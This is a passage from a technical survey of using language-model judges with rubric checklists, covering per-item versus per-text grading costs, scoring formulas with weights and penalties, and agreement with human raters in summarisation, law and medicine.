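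Judging each item in a separate call costs more, but the cost rises much less than the number of requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three fast, lower-priced models judge the same 1,021 texts with one call per text and with one call per item. One call per item took 5,003 requests, nearly five times as many, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost is for the judge's output, including its reasoning, and the judge produces output for every item either way. Providers also discount instructions that are repeated across many requests.

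| Judge | Cost, one call per item | Cost, one call per text | Verdicts that differ between the two | Verdicts that differ when the call per text is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The last column, which is based on a tenth of the texts, suggests that about half of the differences between the two methods are ordinary run-to-run variation. Many criteria also had several grades, so a difference may be a single step on a scale.

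Using one call per text instead of one per item generally changed accuracy against human labels little. On the two of nine data sets with only yes-or-no items, chemistry exam answers and health advice, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points for any of the three judges. The change was sometimes larger on the other sets. Two judges gained about six points on learner essays when they saw the whole rubric at once, and one of them lost five points on answers to general questions.

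By contrast, *RubricEval* (2026), which tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts about whether responses follow instructions, found that judging items separately was more accurate than judging the whole checklist at once. GPT-4o was right only 56% of the time on a deliberately hard subset of these cases, so separate calls may help more with difficult items or older judges. *Autorubric* uses separate calls by default but did not compare them with a single call.

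A failed request also loses more verdicts when it covers a whole checklist. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, nine failed requests in the per-item run lost nine verdicts, while five in the whole-checklist run lost 24. The software recorded three of the nine missing verdicts as "unmet", although the judge had not assessed those items.

Separate calls become expensive for long texts, because the judge rereads the whole text for each item. *Autorubric* reports the cost of grading three AI research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with about 14 items each. Two judges gave 5,586 verdicts for $130, at about 4 cents a verdict for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and under 1 cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The system that wrote the longest reports was the most expensive to grade.

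The least informative option is a bare count, in which the judge reads the text and the checklist and returns only the number of items met. By the token counts in Rao and Callison-Burch, removing all visible output from the per-text calls would cut Luna's bill by at most about 38% and Gemini's by 12%, because the rest of the bill is for the prompt and hidden reasoning. But a count of 2 for review C could refer to any of six pairs of items, so nobody can weight the items or find out which verdict was wrong.

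Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of scoring summaries with a checklist in *HelloBench*, a test of long text generation. When GPT-4o read the checklist and gave each summary a single grade from 0 to 10, the Spearman correlation with human grades was 0.15. When it gave a verdict on each item and the researchers averaged the verdicts, the correlation was 0.26. GPT-4o answered all the items in one call to save money, so the benefit of separate verdicts does not depend on separate calls.

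Decision models are a cheaper alternative. They return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so an auditor gets a confidence figure for each item but no written explanation to check. One of them, Jev, judged all nine data sets for about 6 cents, compared with $1.84 for Luna, and was significantly less accurate than the language models in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

A verdict can also be decided by a vote across several grading calls. *Autorubric* supports majority, weighted, unanimous and any-vote rules, and includes a test on CHARM-100, a set of synthetic chatbot conversations with reference grades on six criteria. Taking three or five votes from the same model, instead of one, raised Gemini 3 Flash's share of exact matches with the reference grades by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. Each setting was run only once, so these small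 changes may be due to chance, and they give little reason to pay for three to five times as many calls.

### Partial credit and items that do not apply

A yes-or-no verdict enters the score as 1 or 0, but some graders allow values in between. *HelloBench* words its items as yes-or-no questions, yet its judge can grade each one 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A grade of 0.75 means acceptable, so 0.5 is below the pass mark. The published scores are rescaled by subtracting 0.75 and multiplying by 4, then reported in percent, so a text with 0.5 on every item scores -100 and a perfect text scores 100.

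Judges have trouble using middle grades. On CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On the four criteria with ordered grades, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, although it was within one grade at least 85% of the time. It leaned towards the top grade. Of 34 responses labelled "moderately helpful", it rated 31 "very helpful", which raises the criterion's value from 0.67 to 1 for each of them. The set has only one yes-or-no criterion, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in agreement comes from the grades and how much from the difficulty of what each criterion measures.

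Sometimes a judge cannot decide on an item, perhaps because the text refers to a missing attachment, or the item does not apply. *Autorubric* has four settings for these cases. The default, "skip", removes the item from both the points earned and the points available. The other three give the item zero, give it partial credit such as one half, or treat it as a failure.

Suppose the judge had answered "cannot assess" for review D on item 1 instead of "not met". D meets the other three items, which have a total weight of 4. If item 1 is skipped, D's weighted score is 4/4, or 1.00. If the item gets half credit, the score is 5.5/7, or 0.79, and if it gets zero, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. A review that never states the problem could therefore get a perfect score because of one doubtful verdict.

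"Not applicable" verdicts are fairly common when the judge is allowed to give them. On CHARM-100's specificity criterion, nine of the reference labels are "not applicable". Gemini 3 Flash gave that verdict 16 times, ten of them wrongly. A report that skips items should therefore state how many it skipped.

### The scoring formulas

The simplest coverage score is a plain share. With $v_i = 1$ if the output meets item *i* and 0 otherwise, and *m* items,

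$$\text{plain share} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i$$

Review C scores 2/4 and review D scores 3/4. The formula treats naming a function as equal to identifying the bug.

A weighted share corrects this. ResearcherBench, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, uses

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item *i*. The researchers who wrote the items gave a weight of 3 to core findings, 2 to supporting points and 1 to details that are nice to have. Of the 931 items, 14% have weight 3, 51% have weight 2 and 35% have weight 1. The weighted share of review C is (3 + 2)/7, and that of D is (2 + 1 + 1)/7, so C now leads.

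HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with items written by 262 physicians, adds penalties. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, write out its rule. Each item has a nonzero point value $w_i$ between -10 and 10, and the score of a response is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, v_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

A response that meets every positive item and triggers no penalty scores 1. A negative item is "met" when the response contains the fault it describes, and the judge's instructions must make this clear.

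Suppose the checklist has a fifth item, "Reports a problem that is not there", worth -3 points, and review C also falsely claims that a loop in the same function never ends. C's total falls from 5 to 2, and its score to 2/7.

| Formula | Review C | Review D | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 0.50 | 0.75 | D |
| Weighted share | 0.71 | 0.57 | C |
| Weighted share, with a penalty of 3 for C | 0.29 | 0.57 | D |
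| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | neither |

The lead changes twice, although the verdicts on the four original items stay the same. Both reviews meet item 2, so it does not affect the order. Without the penalty, C leads whenever item 1 weighs more than items 3 and 4 together. A penalty of more than one point reverses the order. The final scores alone do not show that the winner depends on such small margins.

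A response can score below zero on HealthBench if its penalties outweigh the points it earns. Shi and colleagues found that a substantial proportion of responses from their Llama models scored zero or less. The benchmark averages the scores of all conversations, weighting each conversation equally regardless of how many items it has, and then clips the average to the range 0 to 1, so a negative average becomes 0.

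*Autorubric* uses the same fraction but clips each response's score before averaging rather than after. If one response scores -0.4 and another 0.6, their average is 0.1 under HealthBench's rule. Under *Autorubric*'s rule, the scores become 0 and 0.6 and the average is 0.3. Clipping each score limits how far a few disastrous outputs can lower the average, which is a drawback when the evaluator most needs to know about those outputs. For rubrics that contain only penalties, the software starts at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points that the response triggers.

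All-or-nothing scoring passes a response only if it meets every item. It suits requirements that are useless when partly met, such as the steps of a safety procedure, but it makes long lists hard to pass. If a response has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 14 items, it has a 49% chance of meeting them all. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of items would reject about half of all perfect responses.

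An experiment in *Autorubric* shows that the average score can rise while the number of perfect responses barely changes. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small language model with rubric scores as the reward and tested it on 81 prompts with about seven rubric items each. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. When they generated new responses and used a different judge, the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795, but the number of perfect responses rose only from 25 to 26.

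### Where the weights come from

ResearcherBench's weights are the judgement of its item writers. Que and colleagues estimated theirs from data. Five annotators gave verdicts on the items for a sample of texts and also gave each text an overall score. Linear regression then found the weights with which the verdicts best reproduced the overall scores:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Here *y* is the overall score and $x_i$ is the verdict on item *i*. On summaries, the weighted score had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with human grades, compared with 0.26 for the plain average of the same items. The correlations for BLEU and ROUGE-L were both slightly below zero. The regression also used texts from four of the seven models that wrote the summaries, which may inflate the weighted score's correlation. Even so, the weights added less to the correlation than the separate verdicts did.

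Regression can also recover weights that people used but did not publish. RiceChem contains 1,240 answers to college chemistry exams, with teaching assistants' verdicts on checklist items and their total marks, but not the points each item was worth. For three of the four questions, *Autorubric* reproduces the marks almost exactly with weights close to 1 or 2. The fit is poor for the fourth question, where graders had adjusted 51 of the 298 totals by hand and had given 13 answers full marks without ticking any item.

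### What a plain share leaves out

Text that no item covers leaves a plain share unchanged, so false statements outside the list and padding cost nothing.

Adding items about these faults helps only partly. In another experiment in *Autorubric*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote reviews of ten scientific papers, and a judge scored them on ten items, including conciseness and a penalty for misrepresenting the paper. A second model then rewrote the reviewing instructions to address the failed items, and the score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. But the new instructions asked for more structure and detail, and the share of reviews that passed the conciseness item fell from 100% to 50%. Between 40% and 60% of the reviews still contained invented details, which would probably matter more to a reader than several of the items that improved.

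An item about length also needs a judge that can assess length. In CHARM-100, 14 responses are labelled "too verbose". Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified two of them and rated 11 "just right", although it identified 14 of the 20 that were too brief. A word count is a better way to measure length.

Items that depend on one another distort the total in a different way. One RiceChem question gives two points for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionisation energy and one point for partly explaining it. The graders treated these as alternatives. With rounded weights the eight items add up to 9, but the best answers earned 8, so a perfect answer has a weighted share of only 0.89. When a judge is given the "partly" item on its own, nothing marks it as an alternative, and a full explanation also contains a partial one. Gemini 3 Flash's verdict on this item matched the graders' in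 5 of 32 answers, far fewer than expected by chance. A single item with three grades, worth 0, 1 or 2 points, would avoid both problems.

Dependent items, like repeated ones, can lower a text's score twice for one mistake. If a reviewer misidentifies the function that opens the file, an item on the function's name and another on how its callers should change would both fail.

A response can also pass an item by mentioning a point that it gets wrong. The comment "You don't need to worry about the file staying open when parsing fails" gives the wrong advice, but it would pass an item that read "Mentions that the file may stay open". About 40% of ResearcherBench's items match a keyword search for "mention" and similar terms. Item 1 in the example is stricter because it requires the review to state that the file does stay open. Stricter items can be harder to judge. On ResearcherBench, the two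 judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as strengths and limitations, compared with 21.5% overall.

### Negative items and precision

A negative item is the less demanding remedy for false statements, because it needs only one more verdict. A specific item, such as "States that the loop never ends", is easy to judge but catches only an error that someone predicted. A general one, such as "Reports a problem that is not there", catches more errors, but the judge has to check every claim in the review against the code. Either kind deducts a fixed number of points, so a review with five false alarms loses the same three points as a review with one.

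A precision term accounts for every error in a text. Precision here is the fraction of the text's statements that are correct. The F-score combines precision with coverage, using the same harmonic mean as ROUGE-L.

Review C makes three statements: the file stays open, a `finally` block would close it, and the loop never ends. The last is a false alarm, so C's precision is 0.67, while D's is 1 because everything in it is correct. Combining precision with the weighted shares of 0.71 for C and 0.57 for D gives F-scores of 0.69 and 0.73. D leads, but by much less than under the three-point penalty. With four more false alarms, C's precision would be 2/7 and its F-score 0.41, while its score under the penalty would still be 0.29.

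CRScore, a metric for code review comments, reports both precision and recall. The designer of such a metric must also decide which statements count as correct. If a statement must match a checklist item, reporting a real bug that the item writers missed lowers precision, just as an extra remark lowers BLEU. If a statement only has to be true of the code, reporting that bug doesn't lower precision, but neither does adding trivial but true remarks.

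## How closely checklist scores agree with human raters

A coverage score can replace a human reader only if the two agree. People can apply the same checklist as the judge model, which tests whether the model's verdicts are right. They can also rate the texts without seeing the checklist, which tests whether its items capture what readers value. Most published studies include neither test. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge model explicitly validated it against people.

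### How a validation study works

A validation study starts with a sample of texts, usually from several systems of different quality. Ideally, at least two people score each text without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge scores the same texts, and the researchers compute agreement on single verdicts, whole responses or the ranking of systems. The statistic should fit the decision that depends on the score. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, uses rank correlations because its purpose is to rank systems. It also reports a kappa for pass or fail, the decision that matters most in German grading.

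A judge's agreement with human raters is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. A kappa of 0.55 between judge and person is poor if two people reach 0.90 and good if they reach 0.60. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore compares its judge's kappa with the range of kappas across the ten pairs of its five annotators. *DeepSurvey* (2026) uses a replacement test, which replaces one person on the panel with the judge and recomputes the group's agreement. Running the test with random ratings instead of the judge's shows how far agreement falls when the replacement ratings carry no information.

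A judge's correlation with human ratings can be fairly compared with the correlation between humans only if both are measured the same way. Suppose that any two people's ratings correlate at 0.50 and that all their disagreement is independent noise. The average of three people's ratings contains less noise, so a fourth person's ratings would correlate with it at 0.61. A judge that correlated with this average at 0.55 would seem to beat the human figure of 0.50, although it would agree with the average less than another person would.

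*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares its judge with the consensus of three raters, but compares the raters with each other in pairs. According to *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same mismatch made judges look better than people on a rubric for task quality. When both were compared in pairs, the average correlation was 0.418 between a judge and a person and 0.474 between two people, so the judges reached 88% of the human level. On two more subjective rubrics, they reached only 58% and 66%.

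### CheckEval on summaries and conversations

The main comparison of checklists with older scores on ordinary generated text comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The team took broad criteria, such as the coherence of a summary, and had people divide each one into parts. The parts of coherence are staying on topic, logical flow and a consistent point of view. The team wrote one yes-or-no question for each part, such as "Does the summary present information in a logical order?"

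GPT-4o then added seven questions that approach the same three parts from other angles and 13 that are more specific. A filter removes questions that overlap, belong to another criterion or for which a "yes" does not indicate quality. It removed none of the coherence questions, which left 23. The lists for fluency, relevance and consistency with the source article have 35, 26 and 29 questions. The judge reads the article, the summary and a group of related questions in one prompt. The score for a criterion is the unweighted share of "yes" answers.

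Lee and colleagues tested 12 judge models, all since replaced by newer models. Nine were open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and the others were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The main data set was SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries by 16 systems with human ratings on the four criteria (*AllSummedUp*, 2025). Its experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without using the checklist, so the comparison tests both the judge model and the choice of questions.

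The main competing method was G-Eval (2023), in which the judge follows a set of evaluation steps and gives one rating per criterion. The table shows how well each score matched the experts' ratings of individual summaries, averaged over the four criteria. The BLEU figures come from *SummScore* (2022), which used a test portion of SummEval. They are the range of Pearson and Spearman correlations for single criteria and are only roughly comparable with the rest.

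| Score | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 to 0.22 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| G-Eval, average of 12 judges | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| CheckEval, average of 12 judges | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| G-Eval with its best judge, Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CheckEval with its best judge, Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The overlap metrics agree with human raters far less than either kind of judge does. But one of four older metrics that use small neural networks reached 0.47, about the same as the average judge with a checklist.

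The checklist's lead over single ratings is smaller and depends on the judge. By Spearman's correlation, CheckEval did better than G-Eval with all 12 judges, but by Kendall's it did better with nine, tied with one and did worse with two. Judges that did badly with G-Eval gained the most, so a checklist seems to help more when a judge handles rating scales badly. Mistral Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45 and GPT-4o's from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

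The gain also depends on the criterion. These are the average Spearman correlations over the 12 judges:

| Criterion | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Agreement with human raters on relevance did not improve, which may be partly because of the checklist questions. One of them is whether the summary uses the same terminology as the article, which is a poor sign of whether it selects the important facts.

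On Topical-Chat, a set of conversational replies, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for G-Eval and 0.55 for CheckEval, compared with 0.24 for ROUGE-L. Two of the 12 judges did worse with CheckEval than with G-Eval. On QAGS, which tests only whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources, nine of the 12 did better with CheckEval.

Most of the benefit came from the handwritten questions. The 15 original questions for SummEval gave an average correlation of 0.46 by themselves, and the full list of 113 gave 0.48. Weighting the questions did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues estimated the weights by regression on a fifth of the data, much as Que and colleagues did for long texts, and only two of the 12 judges improved.

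CheckEval's checklist was most useful for good texts, where single ratings were weakest. Among summaries that people had rated 3 or higher, its correlation with human ratings of fluency was 0.34, compared with 0.16 for G-Eval's single ratings. This matters because current models' output is mostly fluent. Among poor texts, single ratings sometimes did better. For bad conversational replies, nearly every answer to the questions about whether the reply used the supplied facts was "no", so the checklist could not separate bad replies from worse ones, while a rating scale could.

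Three people also applied the checklist to 20 summaries. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 to 0.73 with those of three large judges, and 0.69 with the experts' original ratings. The checklist did not reproduce the ratings exactly even when people answered it, so some of the remaining disagreement must come from the questions or the ratings. The sample is small and was chosen to span a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.55 in the table.

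More recent judges still need such tests. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, rate 320 SummEval summaries using the original rating guidelines. The average of the five ratings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.50 with the experts' ratings. Han and Kim computed this correlation differently from Lee and colleagues, so comparing the two results does not show how much judges have improved. Splitting each guideline into a list of smaller criteria gave a correlation of 0.48, a difference within the margin of error. But the judges still gave one overall rating, so this did not test separate yes-or-no verdicts.

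### The reported rise of 0.45 in agreement between judges

Lee and colleagues put more weight on their finding that judges agree with one another more when they use the checklist. They report an average rise of 0.45, which matches the average gain over G-Eval in Krippendorff's alpha across six overlapping groups of judges and two data sets. Alpha is read like kappa but works for any number of raters. For all 12 judges together, it rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat.

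The true gain is probably smaller. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, rose by only about 0.23 on average. With yes-or-no answers and none missing, alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be almost identical, and for CheckEval they are. But when Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's Topical-Chat ratings to two categories, the three large judges had an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.57. At least one of these must be wrong, and the alpha is more likely to be, because each judge's ratings correlated fairly well with the same human ratings. That would be surprising if the judges agreed with each other no better than chance.

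The checklist raised agreement among all 12 judges, measured by kappa, from 0.28 to 0.48 on SummEval and from about 0.39 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat, when G-Eval's ratings were converted to two categories. A score therefore depends less on which judge a researcher chooses.

Judges can come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. On the relevance questions, the three large judges had a kappa of 0.88 with one another, while three people who answered the same questions for 100 summaries had a kappa of 0.53. The kappa for all six raters together was 0.49. If the judges agreed as closely on those 100 summaries as on the whole set, the average kappa between a judge and a person was only about 0.35. Relevance is also the criterion on which the checklist did not improve correlation with the experts.

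Han and Kim tested directly whether increasing agreement between judges also increases their agreement with human raters. They found the parts of each rubric on which their judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite those parts more clearly without seeing any human ratings. Alpha between the judges rose by 0.069 on SummEval, while their correlation with the experts changed by -0.007 (95% confidence interval -0.037 to 0.021). The clearer wording led the judges to read the rubric more similarly, but the procedure could not show whether the experts read it the same way.

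### Single verdicts in law and medicine

Expert fields are a harder test because a verdict often depends on knowing the subject. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 649 Chinese legal questions, for which legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no items. To validate the judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, three legal experts each applied the items to 300 answers, which came from six models answering 50 sampled questions. At the benchmark's average of 19 items per question, each expert gave about 5,700 verdicts.

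The judge agreed with an expert on 79.36% of items on average, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items.

Agreement elsewhere is often higher. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 items about solutions to reasoning problems, with a kappa of 0.76. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. Because agreement varies this much, results from one field are a weak guide to another, including code review and program code.

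Average agreement can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority verdict of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Agreement was highest on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help and lowest on whether it embellished what the user had said. Voting did not improve on the best single judge, which had a kappa of 0.75.

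*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for item-level agreement by comparing physicians' verdicts with each other. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no items. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases, giving 82,500 verdicts per group. The table reports agreement as macro-F1, which gives yes and no verdicts equal weight.

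| Compared with the physicians' verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The other group of physicians | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.826 |

Off-the-shelf judges thus agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. The trained judge did better, possibly because training on many physicians' verdicts can teach a model their common standard without any one physician's mistakes. Its figure may be too high, however. None of the 11 models' answers were in its training data, but the training answers apparently came from the same 250 cases, so the judge had probably seen the items before.

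GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of items as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups. Rankings changed less than scores. GPT-5.1 and the trained judge agreed on two of the top three models and four of the top five.

Strictness matters more if a score has a threshold. Zheng and colleagues use one because a plain share gives credit for scattered correct points in an answer that misses the core of the case. With $s_i$ for the number of items that answer *i* meets, *n* answers and 30 items per case,

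$$\text{CACS@}k = \frac{100}{n\,(30-k+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ s_i-k+1)$$

With *k* = 10, an answer scores 0 if it meets 9 items, 4.8 if it meets 10 and 52.4 if it meets 20. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of items on average, but its thresholded score was 32.9.

The threshold comes from answers that one group of physicians wrote to 285 cases. Another group of physicians found that these answers met 10.19 of the 30 items on average. However, the benchmark applies this threshold to scores from GPT-5.1, which is stricter than physicians. At the average rates above, if physicians would mark 14 items as met in an answer, GPT-5.1 would mark about 10.

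The physicians' own answers met about 34% of the checklist items, fewer than any of the 11 models, whose averages ran from 39.6% to 52.1% under the stricter judge. The checklists probably reward thoroughness that physicians do not think necessary, since it is unlikely that every model gives better medical advice than a physician answering the same question.

### Which design choices change agreement

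Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much a judge's results depend on its prompt, rating scale, model and reasoning effort. One of their tasks resembles a checklist item that includes its own answer, though they did not test checklists. Ten judge models graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the correct answers provided. Each model was tested with three levels of prompt detail and two of reasoning effort, which made 60 judge designs.

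The designs were correct 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is partly circular, because the majority verdict was counted as correct wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed. People decided the correct verdict only for the remaining 47 items, which are labelled ambiguous in the table. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Each row shows the average effect of changing one design choice while keeping the others fixed.

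| Choice changed | Accuracy (points) | Leniency (points) | Verdicts that change | Verdicts that change, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 1.2 | 23.2 | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Prompt detail | 0.4 | 18.1 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.0% | 13.5% |

The choice of judge model matters most, especially when the right verdict is debatable. Reasoning effort had no significant effect on any of these measures. Prompt detail hardly changed accuracy but made the judges stricter, and average leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Coverage scores from the same judge may therefore not be comparable if the prompts differ.

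The other tasks were to rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, with the average of 10 or 15 people's ratings as the standard. Changing the rating scale shifted toxicity ratings by an average of 0.19 points, and by as much as 0.93, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of this shift came from a scale from -3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic. Longer prompts raised agreement (alpha) between judges and people on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941 but made no difference on sentiment, where alpha was already 0.96. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from people's ratings by more than a third.

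Prompts can matter more for checklist verdicts on specialist material. Han and Kim compared how well two prompts reproduced physicians' verdicts from HealthBench. Using the majority verdict of five judges, a simple prompt reached a macro-F1 of 0.681, while HealthBench's official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, reached 0.619. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

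*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding representative examples and background information to a rubric raised agreement between automated and human raters on essays and instruction following, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. A reference text can help even more. In *RAVEL* (2026), which tested whether a judge and human raters preferred the same text in a pair, removing the reference from the judge's prompt reduced agreement by up to 36%, while removing the rubric or the list of traits reduced it by 11% to 13.5%. A reference is therefore still useful when a judge compares meaning instead of counting words.

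### Why rankings of systems agree better than single scores

The judge in *LEXRUBRIC* disagreed with experts on a fifth of all items but ranked the six models in a similar order. The average Kendall correlation between its ranking and an expert's was 0.800, which means that, on average, they ordered one or two of the 15 pairs of models differently.

Averaging explains most of this. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a share *a* of the items that a response meets and wrongly passes a share *b* of those it does not meet. If the true coverage is *p*, the expected coverage by the judge's count is

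$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b = b + p\,(1-a-b)$$

If two systems' responses truly meet 14 and 13 of 20 items, their expected scores from a judge with *a* = *b* = 0.2 are 0.62 and 0.59. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 0.05 to 0.03 but do not reverse it.

When the gap between two responses is 0.03, the judge puts the better one first only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half, because its random errors alone give each score a standard deviation of about 0.09. With 50 responses per system, the standard deviation of each average falls to about 0.013, and the judge ranks the systems correctly about 95% of the time, although its individual verdicts are no more accurate.

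Real data show the same pattern. *OpinSummEval* (2023) tested G-Eval, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, on summaries of customer reviews. Across four criteria, the Kendall correlation between G-Eval's scores and human ratings was 0.45 to 0.56 for systems but only 0.23 to 0.36 for single summaries. A developer can therefore use a judge to decide which of two models is better even if it is too unreliable to accept or reject individual answers.

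The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error for both systems and that the errors are independent. If the judge also wrongly passes one extra item in every response from the weaker system, perhaps because that system writes more confidently, the weaker system's score rises from 0.59 to 0.64 and it ranks above the stronger one. Scoring more responses would then make the wrong ranking more certain.

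A second judge may not reveal such an error, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared four judges on seven data sets that have items with several grades. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, with average weighted kappas of 0.38 to 0.70 between judges and 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and labels. In the legal benchmark, three other judges ranked 18 models almost exactly as Qwen3.6-27B did, with Kendall correlations of 0.974 to 0.987. This agreement is partly due to four very weak models that any judge would rank last, and it is not evidence that experts would agree with the rankings.

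Errors that don't cancel can badly distort a ranking, as overlap metrics show. *SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced the data set, ranked whole systems by BLEU with 11 reference texts per article. The Kendall correlations with the experts' rankings were only 0.07 to 0.33, depending on the criterion. BLEU can agree much more closely with human judgement on other material. When *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared it with human counts of the facts that summaries conveyed, the system-level correlations were 0.30 and 0.57 on two sets of news summaries and 0.79 on summaries of chat conversations.

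## Why judges and human raters still disagree

Judge models would sometimes disagree with human raters even if the models never misread a text, because raters disagree with each other about the same item.

### Physicians who split on the same item

HealthBench adds points for good content and subtracts them for faults. It also includes physicians' verdicts for checking judges. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. In each case, at least two physicians judged whether one response met one rubric item. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

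Chance could explain much of the agreement on the other 77.5%. The physicians marked items as met 77% of the time, and random marking at that rate would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. These figures imply a kappa of only about 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the verdicts, a measure of how much they differ, among its possible sources. The choice of item accounted for 15.8%, since some items are harder to meet than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, so few graders were unusually strict or lenient. Neither explained the other 81.8%, which includes disagreement between physicians as well as real differences between responses that both physicians noticed. Judging by the share of split cases, disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the total variance.

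Very little predicted where the physicians would split. The choice of item explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Leaving out the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. A statistical model that used the meaning of each conversation, response and item predicted splits no better than guessing.

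Missing information was one of the few factors that helped explain the disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled what was uncertain about the conversation in 8,526 of the cases.

| Source of uncertainty | Cases | Share split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only the medical question itself | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

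The odds of a split (split cases divided by unanimous ones) were 0.39 when information was missing and 0.15 when nothing was uncertain, a ratio of about 2.55. Conversations about questions with no settled medical answer did not have more splits than clear ones. One likely reason missing information is associated with more splits is that graders fill the gaps differently. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a schoolchild.

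Adding the missing context might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in splits. The labels may also partly reflect the type of item, since physicians split most often (in 30% of cases) on items about whether a response should seek more context.

Another weakness of the data is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. A split between two graders does not show which verdict most physicians would give, and two matching verdicts may be a coincidence. No physician graded the same case twice, so the analysis cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from careless mistakes.

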